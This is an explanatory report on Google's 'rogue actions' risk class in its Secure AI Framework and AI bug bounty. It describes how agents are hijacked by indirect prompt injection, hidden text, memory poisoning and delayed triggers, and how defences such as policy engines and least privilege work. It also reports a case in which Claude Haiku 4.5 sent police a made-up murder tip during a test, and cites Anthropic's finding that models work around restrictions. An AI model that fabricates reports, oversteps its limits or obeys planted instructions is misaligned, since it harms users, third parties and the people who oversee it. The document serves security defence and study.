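# Rogue actions as a risk class in Google's Secure AI Framework and AI Vulnerability Reward Program

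## What Google means by a rogue action

In Google's usage, a rogue action is an unintended or harmful act that an AI agent carries out through its tools, either by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. Rogue actions are one of the risks in the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google's guidance on the security risks of AI systems and the controls against them. They are also the highest-paid category in Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP), which pays outside researchers for finding flaws in the company's AI products. SAIF's definition is broader than the AI VRP's because it includes accidents as well as attacks.

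An agent is an AI system that plans steps toward a user's goal and carries them out. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) contrasts this with a standard large language model, which mostly generates content. An agent acts by calling tools, which are outside functions that can send an email, query a database, delete a file or switch on a light. For example, an email assistant might have tools to read its user's inbox, look up contacts and send messages. When the user types "email Mike about the project update", the assistant finds an address, writes the message and calls the sending tool.

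The model inside such an assistant receives a single prompt that combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages the assistant has fetched. Current models separate these parts only loosely, so a sentence in a fetched email can work as a command, which is called prompt injection. The injection is direct when the user types the overriding instruction, and indirect when the instruction is in something the agent reads, such as an email or a calendar invitation, where the user may never notice it. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Google counts jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, though a jailbreaker usually wants the result and the victim of an indirect injection does not.

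A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of security flaws. Google has run one since November 2010. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated AI program on 6 October 2025, by which time Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. The new program's top category covers only attacks that change a victim's account or data and have a clear security impact, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

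SAIF predates the AI VRP; Google first shared it in 2023 (Adkins and Venables, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, 2024). Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, count 15 risks in the framework, which divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Google expanded the framework into SAIF 2.0 on the day it announced the AI VRP, with a risk map and controls specifically for agents.

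### Where the risk map places it

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of the framework, shows which part of the system introduces each risk, where the risk is exposed (where defenders, systems or users can recognise it or run into it), and where an organisation can mitigate it.

Rogue actions are a design risk, introduced when a developer connects agents or plugins to an AI system. Each connection widens the range of actions the model's output can trigger. A model that can only return text to its user cannot act, however badly it reasons. The risk is exposed during use, when model output triggers an unintended action in another extension (Google's older word for what it now mostly calls a tool). It is mitigated where the application handles the model's output and where the developer sets permissions, which Google wants kept to a minimum, perhaps with people helping to decide their scope.

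The word "inadvertently" fits accidents better than attacks, although Google counts both as rogue actions. The same unevenness runs through the definitions.

### Four wordings

The original entry is in Google's *Risks*, the framework's catalogue: "Unintended actions executed by a model-based agent via extensions, whether accidental or malicious." An attacker who plants an instruction intends the resulting action, so "unintended" must mean unintended by the user or the developer, but the entry does not specify which. A shorter version in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* mentions only "unintentional" actions and omits malice, so read literally it would exclude malicious actions.

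In the May 2025 white paper, Díaz and colleagues define rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors". This definition no longer mentions extensions, and it replaces the single criterion with three, any one of which is enough. The paper does not specify whose policy is meant. Elsewhere in the paper, policies are rules that software enforces on an agent, such as a spending limit.

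Google's *Focus on Agents*, the SAIF 2.0 page of October 2025, returns to the original definition but removes the words "via extensions". It omits harm and policy, which Google's engineers had added to the definition five months earlier. Most of the new material on the page is in the examples below the definition.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security practitioners, defines a rogue action as an operation, through tools or APIs (the interfaces by which programs call one another), that is "not aligned with the user's intent". It also has the shortest list of causes, with accidental rogue actions coming from hallucinations or reasoning errors and malicious ones from indirect prompt injection.

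The four wordings cover the same central cases. If the email assistant writes to the wrong Mike, or obeys a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, that is a rogue action under all four. Even filing a newsletter in the wrong folder counts, because none of the wordings requires an unintended action to do any damage.

The definitions disagree when the user asks for something the agent should not do. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to send the client list to a private address, which company policy forbids, and the assistant complies. This is a rogue action under the white paper's wording, because it violates policy, but not under the questionnaire's, because the agent did exactly what its user intended. Whether it counts under the two SAIF entries depends on whose intention "unintended" refers to. The same problem arises when an employee types a prompt that overrides the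 developer's limits and gets the assistant to send mail in a manager's name. Google originally listed prompt injection of any kind among the malicious causes, which would include this case. The SAIF 2.0 page instead lists "indirect prompt injection", in which the user is normally the victim.

Taken literally, the white paper's class is the widest and contains the others. It probably wasn't meant to be that broad. For cases that involve no attacker, the white paper describes a harmful divergence from what the user intended, which is close to the questionnaire's wording.

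### Accidents and attacks

Google attributes accidental rogue actions to mistakes in planning a task, reasoning about it or sensing the environment. The variability of language models can make all of these worse. Even the spacing and order of examples in a prompt can change a model's response, so a harmless difference in input may lead to a different action. Díaz and colleagues also give the example of an agent that misreads the buttons or forms on a complicated website and buys something by accident. Their example of the wrong Mike can happen without a malfunction, because the request was ambiguous and the agent misinterpreted it.

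Malicious rogue actions begin with someone manipulating the model. Besides prompt injection, Google names poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which small changes to an input make the model misjudge it. The SAIF 2.0 page adds that an attacker may hijack the communication between two agents, even when each is secure against direct attack, or plant a delayed trigger, an instruction that stays inactive until an unrelated event sets it off. In Google's example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden rule to open the front door whenever the user says a certain unrelated word.

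Delayed triggers make it harder for an outside observer to tell the two branches apart. Google notes that the resulting action can look spontaneous and unconnected to its source. A user who saw only the door opening could reasonably mistake it for a glitch.

Google also notes that accidental rogue actions are "sometimes known as misalignment". In AI safety research, misalignment often means that a system pursues goals its developers did not want, and "rogue" can suggest the same. Google uses both words without implying such goals, since an agent can take a rogue action simply by picking the wrong contact. OWASP, an open-source security community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, uses "rogue" in the stronger sense. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the "Rogue Agents" entry in terms of misalignment, concealment and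 self-directed action.

Google's definitions would not exclude the actions of an agent that pursued its own goals, because its user would never have intended those actions. But they would fit awkwardly under either branch, because they would result from neither a mistake nor an attack.

### One assistant, five risks

Several other SAIF risks are closely related to rogue actions, and a single incident can involve more than one of them. All of them can affect the email assistant.

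Suppose a message contains white text on a white background that tells an assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. If the assistant's model treats the text as an instruction, that is prompt injection. If the assistant then forwards the invoices, that is a rogue action. Prompt injection can cause a rogue action, but either can occur alone. An assistant with no sending tool can treat the hidden text as an instruction but forward nothing, and an assistant can email the wrong Mike without any injection. In its risk map, Google treats prompt injection as inherent in AI models, because they can confuse instructions with data, but treats rogue actions as a risk that arises only when the model is given tools.

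Suppose the plugin that sends the mail doesn't check who made a request, and an attacker uses that gap to send messages from the user's account. Google calls this an insecure integrated component. The defect is in the software around the model, and the model may not have planned anything. Google says this risk and rogue actions "differ by the degree of model functionality or agency". If the model only passed the request along, the plugin is the first place to look for the fault. If the model chose the step from a wide range of possible actions, the case is a rogue action. An attack that uses a malicious instruction to trick the model and then exploits a plugin's missing checks could reasonably be called both.

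Insecure model output concerns what the assistant writes. Google's example is a user who asks for a promotional email and gets one containing a link to malware. If the user reads the draft and sends it, the agent has taken no action, and the failure is that nobody checked the assistant's output. If the assistant sends the draft itself, the case is harder to classify, because the user did want an email sent, but not one with that link.

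Sensitive data disclosure, the other main risk that Google assigns to agents, occurs when private information reaches someone who should not have it. This can happen without a tool, as when a model outputs a home address it memorised in training. A rogue action can occur without disclosing anything, as when the assistant deletes a folder. The two risks overlap when the assistant forwards the invoices to a stranger, because that one tool call leaks private data and is an operation the user did not intend.

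Google's examples of rogue actions and data disclosure overlap. Díaz and colleagues illustrate rogue actions with an agent that a malicious email manipulates into leaking user data. On the SAIF 2.0 page, Google lists under data disclosure an agent that shares a document with an attacker, writes an email, or opens a website with the secret embedded in its address. The same page puts the example of the wrong Mike, who also receives private data, under rogue actions. The overlap is harmless if "rogue actions" is read as describing what the agent did and "data disclosure" as describing what the victim lost, but a bounty program that sets rewards by category has to choose between them.

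Some leaks fall under disclosure alone. For example, an attacker can get the assistant to include in its reply an image whose web address contains the stolen text. When the user's mail program loads the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. Under Google's questionnaire, a rogue action requires an operation via tools or APIs, and here the agent has only written a reply.

### Shostack's objections

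A month after the white paper appeared, the security writer Adam Shostack reviewed it in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found it useful on the whole and treated it as a high-level threat model that developers could start from and make more specific. Two of his criticisms concern what a rogue action is and who has to prevent it.

The white paper uses "alignment" to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match user intent. Shostack pointed out that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had elsewhere defined alignment by human values and societal goals, and misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The user, the developer and society are three different standards. Shostack asked whose interests the agent is aligned with if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy someone a ticket.

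The agent questionnaire partly resolves the question by specifying the user's intent. However, the SAIF 2.0 page calls accidental rogue actions misalignment without specifying misalignment with what, and DeepMind's definition involves knowing harm, which is nearly the opposite of an accident. Specifying the user also doesn't resolve the Expedia case. If the travel company set up its agent to favour fares with a higher commission, the agent would act against the traveller's intent and so meet the questionnaire's definition. But this would involve neither a reasoning error nor an injection, the only causes Google lists there.

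Shostack's other criticism was that the paper left unclear "who has to do what". Shostack thought most of the tasks in its passage on testing were for Google's customers, but the passage ended by citing Google's own bug bounty as the way to engage outside researchers. Google's later pages divide the work more clearly. Google assigns the mitigation of rogue actions to "model consumers", its term for those who build products on top of AI models, and not to the "model creators" who train them. For each SAIF control, Curry and Beanish separate what Google Cloud already does from what the customer should consider doing. This is the shared-responsibility model Shostack had asked for, though it covers businesses that build on Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform and leaves out the consumer Gemini apps.

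Assigning responsibility for rogue actions to model consumers alone is an oversimplification. In its questionnaire, Google lists a model with built-in safeguards against prompt injection as one of the mitigations, and a product developer who chooses such a model depends on someone else to train it.

### The same risk in other catalogues

The nearest equivalent outside Google is "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model malfunction. The root causes are too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. OWASP's term refers to the weakness, whereas Google's refers to the event. In OWASP's example, a mailbox assistant needs only to read messages but has a plugin that can also send them, and a malicious email directs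 it to forward private information. The assistant has excessive agency as soon as the developer installs the plugin, but the rogue action doesn't happen until the email arrives.

Google's "rogue actions" and OWASP's "excessive agency" are close enough in meaning to cross-reference. FINOS, the financial sector's open-source foundation, links the threat in its catalogue entry *Unintended Action by a Model-Based Agent* to both terms. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025) maps excessive agency to two SAIF risks, rogue actions and insecure integrated components, but warns that its mappings are best-effort and that the bodies behind the other frameworks have not endorsed them. Google also uses OWASP's term in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, which gives app makers much the same advice. Excessive agency has the code LLM06 in OWASP's 2025 list and ranks third in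 the 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026).

Google no longer has sole charge of the risk map. In September 2025, it donated the framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body it had helped launch the year before (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). CoSAI committed to continue updating and expanding the map. Its version has seven roles, compared with SAIF's two. The seven include model provider and application developer, and CoSAI uses them to define who owns each control and whom each risk affects.

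## How an agent comes to take a rogue action, and what limits it

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to summarise the latest project report and send the summary to Mike. In the agent design that Díaz and colleagues describe, an application collects the input, a model plans the work, tools carry it out, and the application displays the result. Any of these steps can go wrong, but most of the harm occurs when the agent calls a tool.

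### From request to action

The application collects the user's typed request and other context, such as the document open on the screen or a sensor reading. A component that Google calls perception converts this material into a form the model can process. Some agents also start work when a certain event occurs, so the user may not be there to notice a mistake. It is hard at this stage to keep track of who wrote what. The user wrote the request, but anyone who can edit the project report in the shared folder can add text for the agent to read.

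The agent then combines the developer's instructions, the request, the report and anything relevant from its memory into one prompt. Google considers it critical to separate these parts clearly, and developers can mark the boundaries with control tokens, but the model processes those tokens as more input. Training can teach a model to ignore commands inside a document, but nothing in its architecture forces it to treat the report only as material to summarise. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that current language models provide no "rigorous separation" between the parts of a prompt.

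This is the central weakness that attackers exploit. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, call prompt injection "the new SQL injection", meaning that it is just as easy to carry out as the older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. But prompt injection is harder to prevent. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, while current language models have no equivalent safeguard.

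The white paper includes a question for developers about whether their agent can "clearly distinguish" trusted input from untrusted input. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, objected that the two can't be separated unambiguously and that the question implies a solution that doesn't exist. He is right that the model itself can't do this, but the software around it can still record where each piece of text came from, and some of Google's defences depend on that record.

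Once the prompt is assembled, the model plans its steps, which in this example might be to find the report, read it, write a summary, look up Mike and send the message. A simple agent picks from workflows that its developer fixed in advance, while a more autonomous one composes its own. Planning often runs in a loop, in which the model takes a step, reads the result and revises the plan. In each cycle, the model may reason badly, drift from the request or read malicious text that redirects it. Errors can compound because later steps build on earlier ones.

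The plan affects the outside world only when the agent calls a tool. The model chooses the tool and fills in its parameters, which for an email are the recipient, the subject and the text. A mail server will deliver a correctly formatted message even if the model chose the wrong recipient. The model also relies on a tool's written description to decide when to use it, so a third party can write a deceptive description that leads the agent to call a harmful function.

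The agent may also save information for later conversations, such as which Mike works on the project. This spares users from repeating themselves, but a mistake or a planted instruction can also persist after the conversation ends. If the developer hasn't isolated users from one another, one user's bad data can affect another user's agent.

Finally, the application formats the reply for display. Unless it cleans the text first, the user's browser may run code hidden in the reply, an attack known as cross-site scripting. Google adds that unsafe output can trigger rogue actions in adjacent systems, which could include another agent that reads the reply.

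### How accidents happen

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a summary to Mike, meaning a colleague on the project, and the assistant picks a client who is also named Mike. The address is valid, the user has permission to send mail, and the summary is accurate, so an ordinary security check can't detect the mistake. The assistant could ask which Mike the user meant, but an assistant that asked about every small ambiguity would save its user little work. The developer has to decide how uncertain the model should be before it asks, and that threshold won't prevent mistakes when the model is confident but wrong.

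A browsing agent has to work out from the page what each button does, whereas a program that buys through an API calls a function built for placing orders. The agent might press "Continue" to see the delivery cost and accidentally place the order. The developer may then struggle to reproduce the error, because the same model can behave differently on the same input.

In a case from July 2026, an agent sent false information to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected webpages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave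 no description of the perpetrator.

Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details or sending anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported. Philadelphia police said the model's false homicide tip went to spam and never reached the centre that vets tips, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

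Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such behaviour as "unintended model actions". Classing the false tip as an accidental rogue action is this report's interpretation, and neither Anthropic nor Google applies that label to it. The case fits the definition in Google's agent questionnaire well, because the agent used a web form to do something that the people running the test did not want, and it invented the content. Unlike the shopping agent that misreads a button, Claude filled in the form much as a real witness might, but it made the mistake of using a live police form for an exercise.

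Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the false tip, because the instructions did not prohibit form submissions. A more likely cause is that Anthropic gave the model a very open-ended task and an incomplete list of prohibitions.

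### How attacks work

An attacker can exploit the same steps. If someone hides an instruction in the shared project report, the assistant reads it with the rest of the text. The model may treat it as a command and add a step to the plan, which the agent then carries out with the user's authority, so the attacker needs no password. A check on whether this user may send this file gives the same result as for a legitimate request.

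Memory can make such an attack persistent. An agent that summarises a malicious document may store the planted instruction as a "fact", which then enters the prompt during later, unrelated tasks. Unless the software has recorded the source, nothing marks the stored fact as text from an outside source. Attackers can also corrupt the reference material that an agent consults.

When several agents work on the same task, one agent's output becomes another's input. Google warns that an attacker who hijacks this exchange can run malicious code. Agents that withstand direct attack may still be vulnerable to attack through another agent, perhaps because developers test each one against hostile users and web pages but let it trust messages from other agents. The receiving agent may also have permissions that the sending agent lacks, so an attacker who can reach only the sender may still be able to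 use the receiver's tools.

A delayed trigger may depend on a keyword, as with the calendar invitation and the front door, or on a certain number of interactions. The instruction has to remain somewhere the model will read it again, such as the agent's memory or a long conversation.

The delay hides the cause because people usually look at what happened just before, and the invitation that planted the rule may be days old. To find the source, an investigator needs records that go back to the original input and show what the agent stored from it. Delay also weakens some defences. A tester who gives an agent a suspicious document and watches its next few actions will see nothing wrong, and a safeguard that restricts an agent that has recently read untrusted data may no longer apply when the trigger fires.

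### Why permissions matter

Google says the severity of a rogue action is "directly proportional to the agent's capabilities". Suppose an agent tries to follow a planted instruction to delete files. If it can only read files, none are lost. If it can edit one folder, the user may lose that folder, and if it has administrator access, the whole company may lose its files. The injected text and the model's mistake are the same in all three cases. Cutting permissions therefore limits the damage without anyone having to predict the mistake or work out whether an attacker caused it.

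"Proportional" is best read loosely, since neither severity nor capability has a unit. One new permission, such as unlocking a door, may add more danger than a dozen others. Díaz and colleagues say the potential damage depends on how sensitive the permitted actions are and what effects they can have in the real world. It also depends on the circumstances. In Philadelphia, the agent needed only the ability to submit a web form, which is harmless on most sites but serious on one that collects evidence about a murder.

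### Approval, least privilege and observability

SAIF has three controls specifically for agents: user approval, limited permissions and observability.

Google's documents differ on how often an agent should ask for approval. The SAIF 2.0 page calls for approval of any action that alters the user's data or acts on the user's behalf, which would include every email it sends. The white paper requires confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising a significant payment or changing security settings. The questionnaire also focuses on high-consequence actions, and it accepts "human-on-the-loop" arrangements, in which a person supervises the agent without necessarily approving each step.

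Both approaches have drawbacks. Willison warns of "prompt fatigue", in which users who see constant requests for confirmation click "yes" to everything. A user asked to approve every email may soon stop reading the names, but if the assistant asks only about critical actions, a message to the wrong Mike will probably go out unchecked. Approval also works only if the prompt shows the details a user needs to spot an error, such as the recipient's full name and address and a list of attachments.

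The second control applies least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. A research agent, for example, should not be able to modify financial accounts. Google also wants permissions to change with each request, so that a general-purpose assistant cannot delete files while it helps with creative writing. For the project summary, the assistant would need permission only to read one report and send one message.

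Willison found it hard to imagine how permissions that change with the task could work well in practice. The only method Willison could think of was to have more AI adjust them, and a prompt injection might influence that AI too. The later SAIF 2.0 page partly addresses this by basing permissions on the user's query and "trusted contextual information", so a document from a stranger would not affect what the agent may do. But the developer still has to decide which context to trust, and a short request may not contain enough information to set the limits. For example, "Email Mike" doesn't specify which Mike the assistant may write to.

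The harm a rogue action can do also depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Curry and Chuvakin advise against giving agents service accounts (accounts for software instead of people) with broad access. They recommend that an agent pass the user's identity and permissions to every tool it calls, so that an employee's AI assistant can't open files the employee couldn't open. This doesn't protect anything the employee can access, such as their own inbox, from an attacker who manipulates the assistant.

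Observability means keeping a record of what the agent read, which tools it called, with what parameters, and ideally how it reasoned. The record lets people discover and correct a rogue action, but it doesn't prevent one. The logs also need protection, because they can contain private data the agent handled. Díaz and colleagues also want developers to label each available action, for instance as read-only or as changing something, so that security software and human reviewers can identify the actions that need attention.

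The Philadelphia case shows how much can depend on this third control. The test was automated and the agent could submit forms, so Anthropic had to find the mistake afterwards. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also applied a coarse form of least privilege by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

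### Rules outside the model

The white paper's strategy has two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, ordinary software that intercepts each tool request before the agent can carry it out. The engine checks the request against fixed rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The rules can depend on whether the action is irreversible, whether it involves money and what the agent did beforehand. Because the engine runs outside the model, a planted instruction that fools the model doesn't change the rules.

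In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500, which implies that it allows anything under $100. Suppose a shopping agent misreads a website and tries to order a $40 cable, a $250 monitor and a $900 laptop. The cable order goes through. The monitor order waits for the user, who can refuse it. The engine blocks the laptop order, and would do so even if the user wanted a laptop.

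The rule guarantees that no single purchase of $100 or more goes through without the user's agreement, whatever happens inside the model. It does not limit the total, so twenty purchases of $90 each would all pass, at a cost of $1,800. To prevent this, the engine would have to count earlier purchases, which the white paper's design permits because its rules can consider the chain of previous actions. But someone has to think of each such gap and write another rule for it. Anthropic's instructions to Claude, which were text in a prompt and not a policy engine, had a similar gap because they listed several forbidden actions but omitted the one that mattered.

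Some gaps are hard to close with any fixed rule. When the assistant summarises the project report and emails it to Mike, it reads a document and then sends a message. It takes the same two steps when it obeys a planted instruction to leak the report. A rule against sending mail after reading a document would block the leak, but the user would lose a useful feature. Díaz and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, which stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. Willison liked this idea and compared it to data-flow analysis, which traces whether an action uses data that an injection may have tainted. But the rule depends on knowing that the source is suspicious, and an attacker may write from an ordinary address or edit a trusted colleague's file.

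### Models that check models

The second layer uses AI for judgments that fixed rules can't make. In adversarial training, developers train the model on many example attacks so that it learns to ignore or flag planted instructions. Guard models, which are typically smaller, inspect inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, such as text in a document that reads like a command. Another model can examine the agent's plan and estimate whether it will cause harm. In principle, this model could detect that the user asked to send Mike a summary but the plan sends the whole report to a stranger.

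These methods give no guarantee. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that novel attacks can still fool the models and that the models can fail unpredictably. They do not consider this layer sufficient on its own for critical or irreversible actions. Google also notes that supporting models, including safety classifiers, have their own vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use against the larger system. The white paper gives no figures for how often either layer fails.

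Willison had trouble seeing why defences without guarantees were worth adding. For example, if a guard model missed one attack in a hundred, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and an attacker who learned from each failure could do better.

The objection is weaker for accidents, because nobody is searching for the cases the checker misses. A checker that caught 99% of wrong recipients would prevent nearly all of those mistakes, though it could not guarantee catching the next one. Against attackers, the second layer can still make success slower and harder, and it may catch a harmful use of summarise-and-send that a fixed rule would allow. It makes sense as an addition to hard limits, as the white paper presents it, but would be a poor reason to relax them.

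Google supports both layers with continuous testing. It uses regression tests to check that old fixes still work, and variant analysis to try altered versions of known attacks. Its red teams simulate attacks on its systems, and outside researchers also test them through the bug bounty.

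## What the reward program counts as a rogue action and what it pays

Google first published criteria for rewarding reports of AI bugs on 26 October 2023. The criteria in Google (2023) grouped attacks by technique, such as writing hostile prompts, tampering with training data or stealing a model. They had no separate category for rogue actions, but Google already offered to pay for reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It accepted reports of backdoors and poisoned training data only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. It didn't pay for jailbreaks in a researcher's own session.

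Before October 2025, AI issues came under Google's Abuse VRP, which deals with misuse of product features. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* treat a security vulnerability as a loophole that Google has to fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a feature that Google wants to keep, so Google adds protections around it. An email assistant that obeys a planted instruction is hard to classify because the attacker has misused a feature, sending email, but the victim suffers much as they would if someone had broken into the account.

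When they announced the AI VRP, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, who manage security engineering at Google, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", TechRadar reported. They also acknowledged confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse. The new program moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and put abuse and security rewards under a single set of rules and tables, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. A single panel now reviews the reports and pays the highest amount either kind of reward allows, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

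A bug qualifies for the program only if interaction with a large language model or another generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A report of a missing permission check that let an attacker read someone's Gmail without involving Gemini would presumably go to Google's general bug bounty instead.

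The program has eight categories, coded S1, S2 and A1 to A6, where the letters probably stand for security and abuse. The categories mostly describe what an attack achieves, whereas the 2023 criteria mostly described how it worked. Poisoning training data and hiding text in an email could therefore both qualify under S1, the code for rogue actions, if they made an agent do the same thing.

### The S1 test

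S1 covers attacks that "modify the state of the victim's account or data" and have "a clear security impact", as quoted by TechRadar. A report has to show both the change to the victim's account or data and its effect on security.

The victim has to be someone other than the attacker, so prompting one's own email assistant to empty one's own inbox does not count. But under a February 2025 version of Google's general bug bounty rules, researchers may target only their own accounts. If the same rule applies to AI bugs, a researcher needs two accounts, one to send the malicious email and one to receive it as the victim.

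The attack also has to change the victim's "account or data". Making the assistant delete a folder or alter a calendar meets this requirement, but making it read a private message and reveal it to the attacker may leave the data unchanged. Google also counts attacks on smart-home devices, although "account or data" describes lights and door locks less naturally than "assets", the word used in the 2023 criteria. heise online's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* gives the example of a manipulated calendar entry that opens shutters and switches lights on or off.

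A rogue action must have a security impact, so trivial changes don't count. An attacker who makes the assistant file a newsletter in the wrong folder has changed a victim's data, but with no obvious effect on security. If the assistant instead files away a warning about a suspicious login, the attacker may gain time to use a stolen password. The tool call is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to explain why the change matters.

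How serious the consequence must be is less clear. heise online describes the category more loosely than TechRadar, as covering changes that compromise a person's security or "do something undesirable". Switching on a light is enough under that description, but under the wording TechRadar quotes, a researcher would have to argue that controlling someone's lights is itself a security problem. That is plausible if it shows that a stranger can operate devices in the victim's home.

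Researchers must also verify their findings and demonstrate a clear threat within the program's scope, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Under its general rules, Google judges impact by what the report demonstrates, not by what the flaw might allow. A video of an assistant repeating a hidden sentence would therefore be weak evidence that the same trick could delete files.

### The other seven categories

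Press coverage of the launch describes the remaining categories and some of their rewards. The descriptions and amounts below come from SecurityWeek, heise online, Miliani's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (2025), and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attack does | Reported base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | Up to $15,000 |
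| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a "user-generated content" warning | Up to $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracts complete and confidential model parameters | Up to $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulates a victim's AI environment | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Probably extracts data that is off limits but not sensitive | Less than $5,000 |
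| Unauthorized product use | Turns on server-side features without authorization | Less than for serious flaws |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else | As little as $100 |

Disputes are most likely over the border between rogue actions and data exfiltration. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward the victim's invoices to a stranger, data has clearly leaked. Whether sending the message also counts as modifying the account is debatable, since the only change may be a new item in the sent folder.

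In a flagship product, a rogue action pays up to $20,000 and exfiltration up to $15,000, so the classification can change the maximum reward by $5,000. In a standard product, both pay up to $15,000. The panel's policy of paying the highest available reward should also reduce disputes. However, SecurityWeek describes that policy as a choice between abuse and security rewards, and it may not apply here because exfiltration is probably a security category, as rogue actions are.

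Context manipulation is close to the early stage of some rogue actions. An assistant's memory could count as the victim's data, so an attacker who plants an instruction there arguably changes that data before the assistant does anything else. But the large difference in reward suggests that Google wants more than this for S1. A researcher who shows only that the instruction stays in memory would probably qualify for the context manipulation reward of up to $5,000. If the researcher also shows that the instruction makes the assistant delete files a week later, the bug could earn up to $20,000.

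This gives researchers a good reason to follow an attack to its consequence. It also means Google pays much less for an early report of a planted instruction than for proof of what the instruction can do, although removing the instruction at the first stage would prevent the later action too.

### Why Google excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections

SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the program's scope, but heise online reports that the qualifying bugs include prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account. The two reports are compatible if Google does not pay for a prompt injection by itself but does pay when the injection leads to a result in one of the eight categories.

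Direct injections and jailbreaks usually don't qualify as S1 because the person typing the prompt is also the person using the account. Someone who gets Gemini to write forbidden text hasn't changed anyone else's data. Indirect injection has a victim because one person writes the instruction and another person's agent carries it out. A direct prompt could in principle reach another person's data in a shared workspace, and by the logic of the categories, the harm would then matter more than how the prompt got in.

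Google's stated reason is that a vulnerability reward program, which it wants to encourage reports of security flaws and abuse, is the wrong "format" for content-related issues. Kotsovinos and Flynn also argue for using each product's feedback function because it records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and train the model against it. A security engineer can often resolve a missing permission check with one fix, but a jailbreak may require retraining, and a slightly different prompt may still work afterwards.

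Paying for every successful injection would have a similar problem. Google considers current models inherently susceptible to prompt injection, and its 2023 criteria excluded issues it already knew about. Rewarding each new wording could bring many reports of one known weakness. Requiring an injection to have a consequence directs researchers to the places where the surrounding software failed to contain that weakness.

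The argument is less convincing against jailbreak bounties in general. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how another developer offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for each new universal jailbreak that could elicit dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That program stayed open for only about a week, but it shows that a company can define a narrow class of jailbreaks and pay for them. The post's summary of Google's program mentions rogue actions with a clear harmful security impact.

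The exclusion also has a drawback for Google. A researcher who finds a reliable way to inject instructions, but no tool that does damage with them, has little financial reason to report it. The same injection could become dangerous when Google connects the agent to a new tool, so the researcher might do better to wait for that than to use the feedback button, which pays nothing.

### What happens to accidents

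SAIF counts an agent's own mistakes as rogue actions, but the reward program's definition of S1 begins with the word "attacks". If an assistant sends a private file to the wrong Mike, there is a victim and perhaps a serious security consequence, but no attacker. The S1 wording therefore implies that the program does not pay for reports of an agent's own mistakes.

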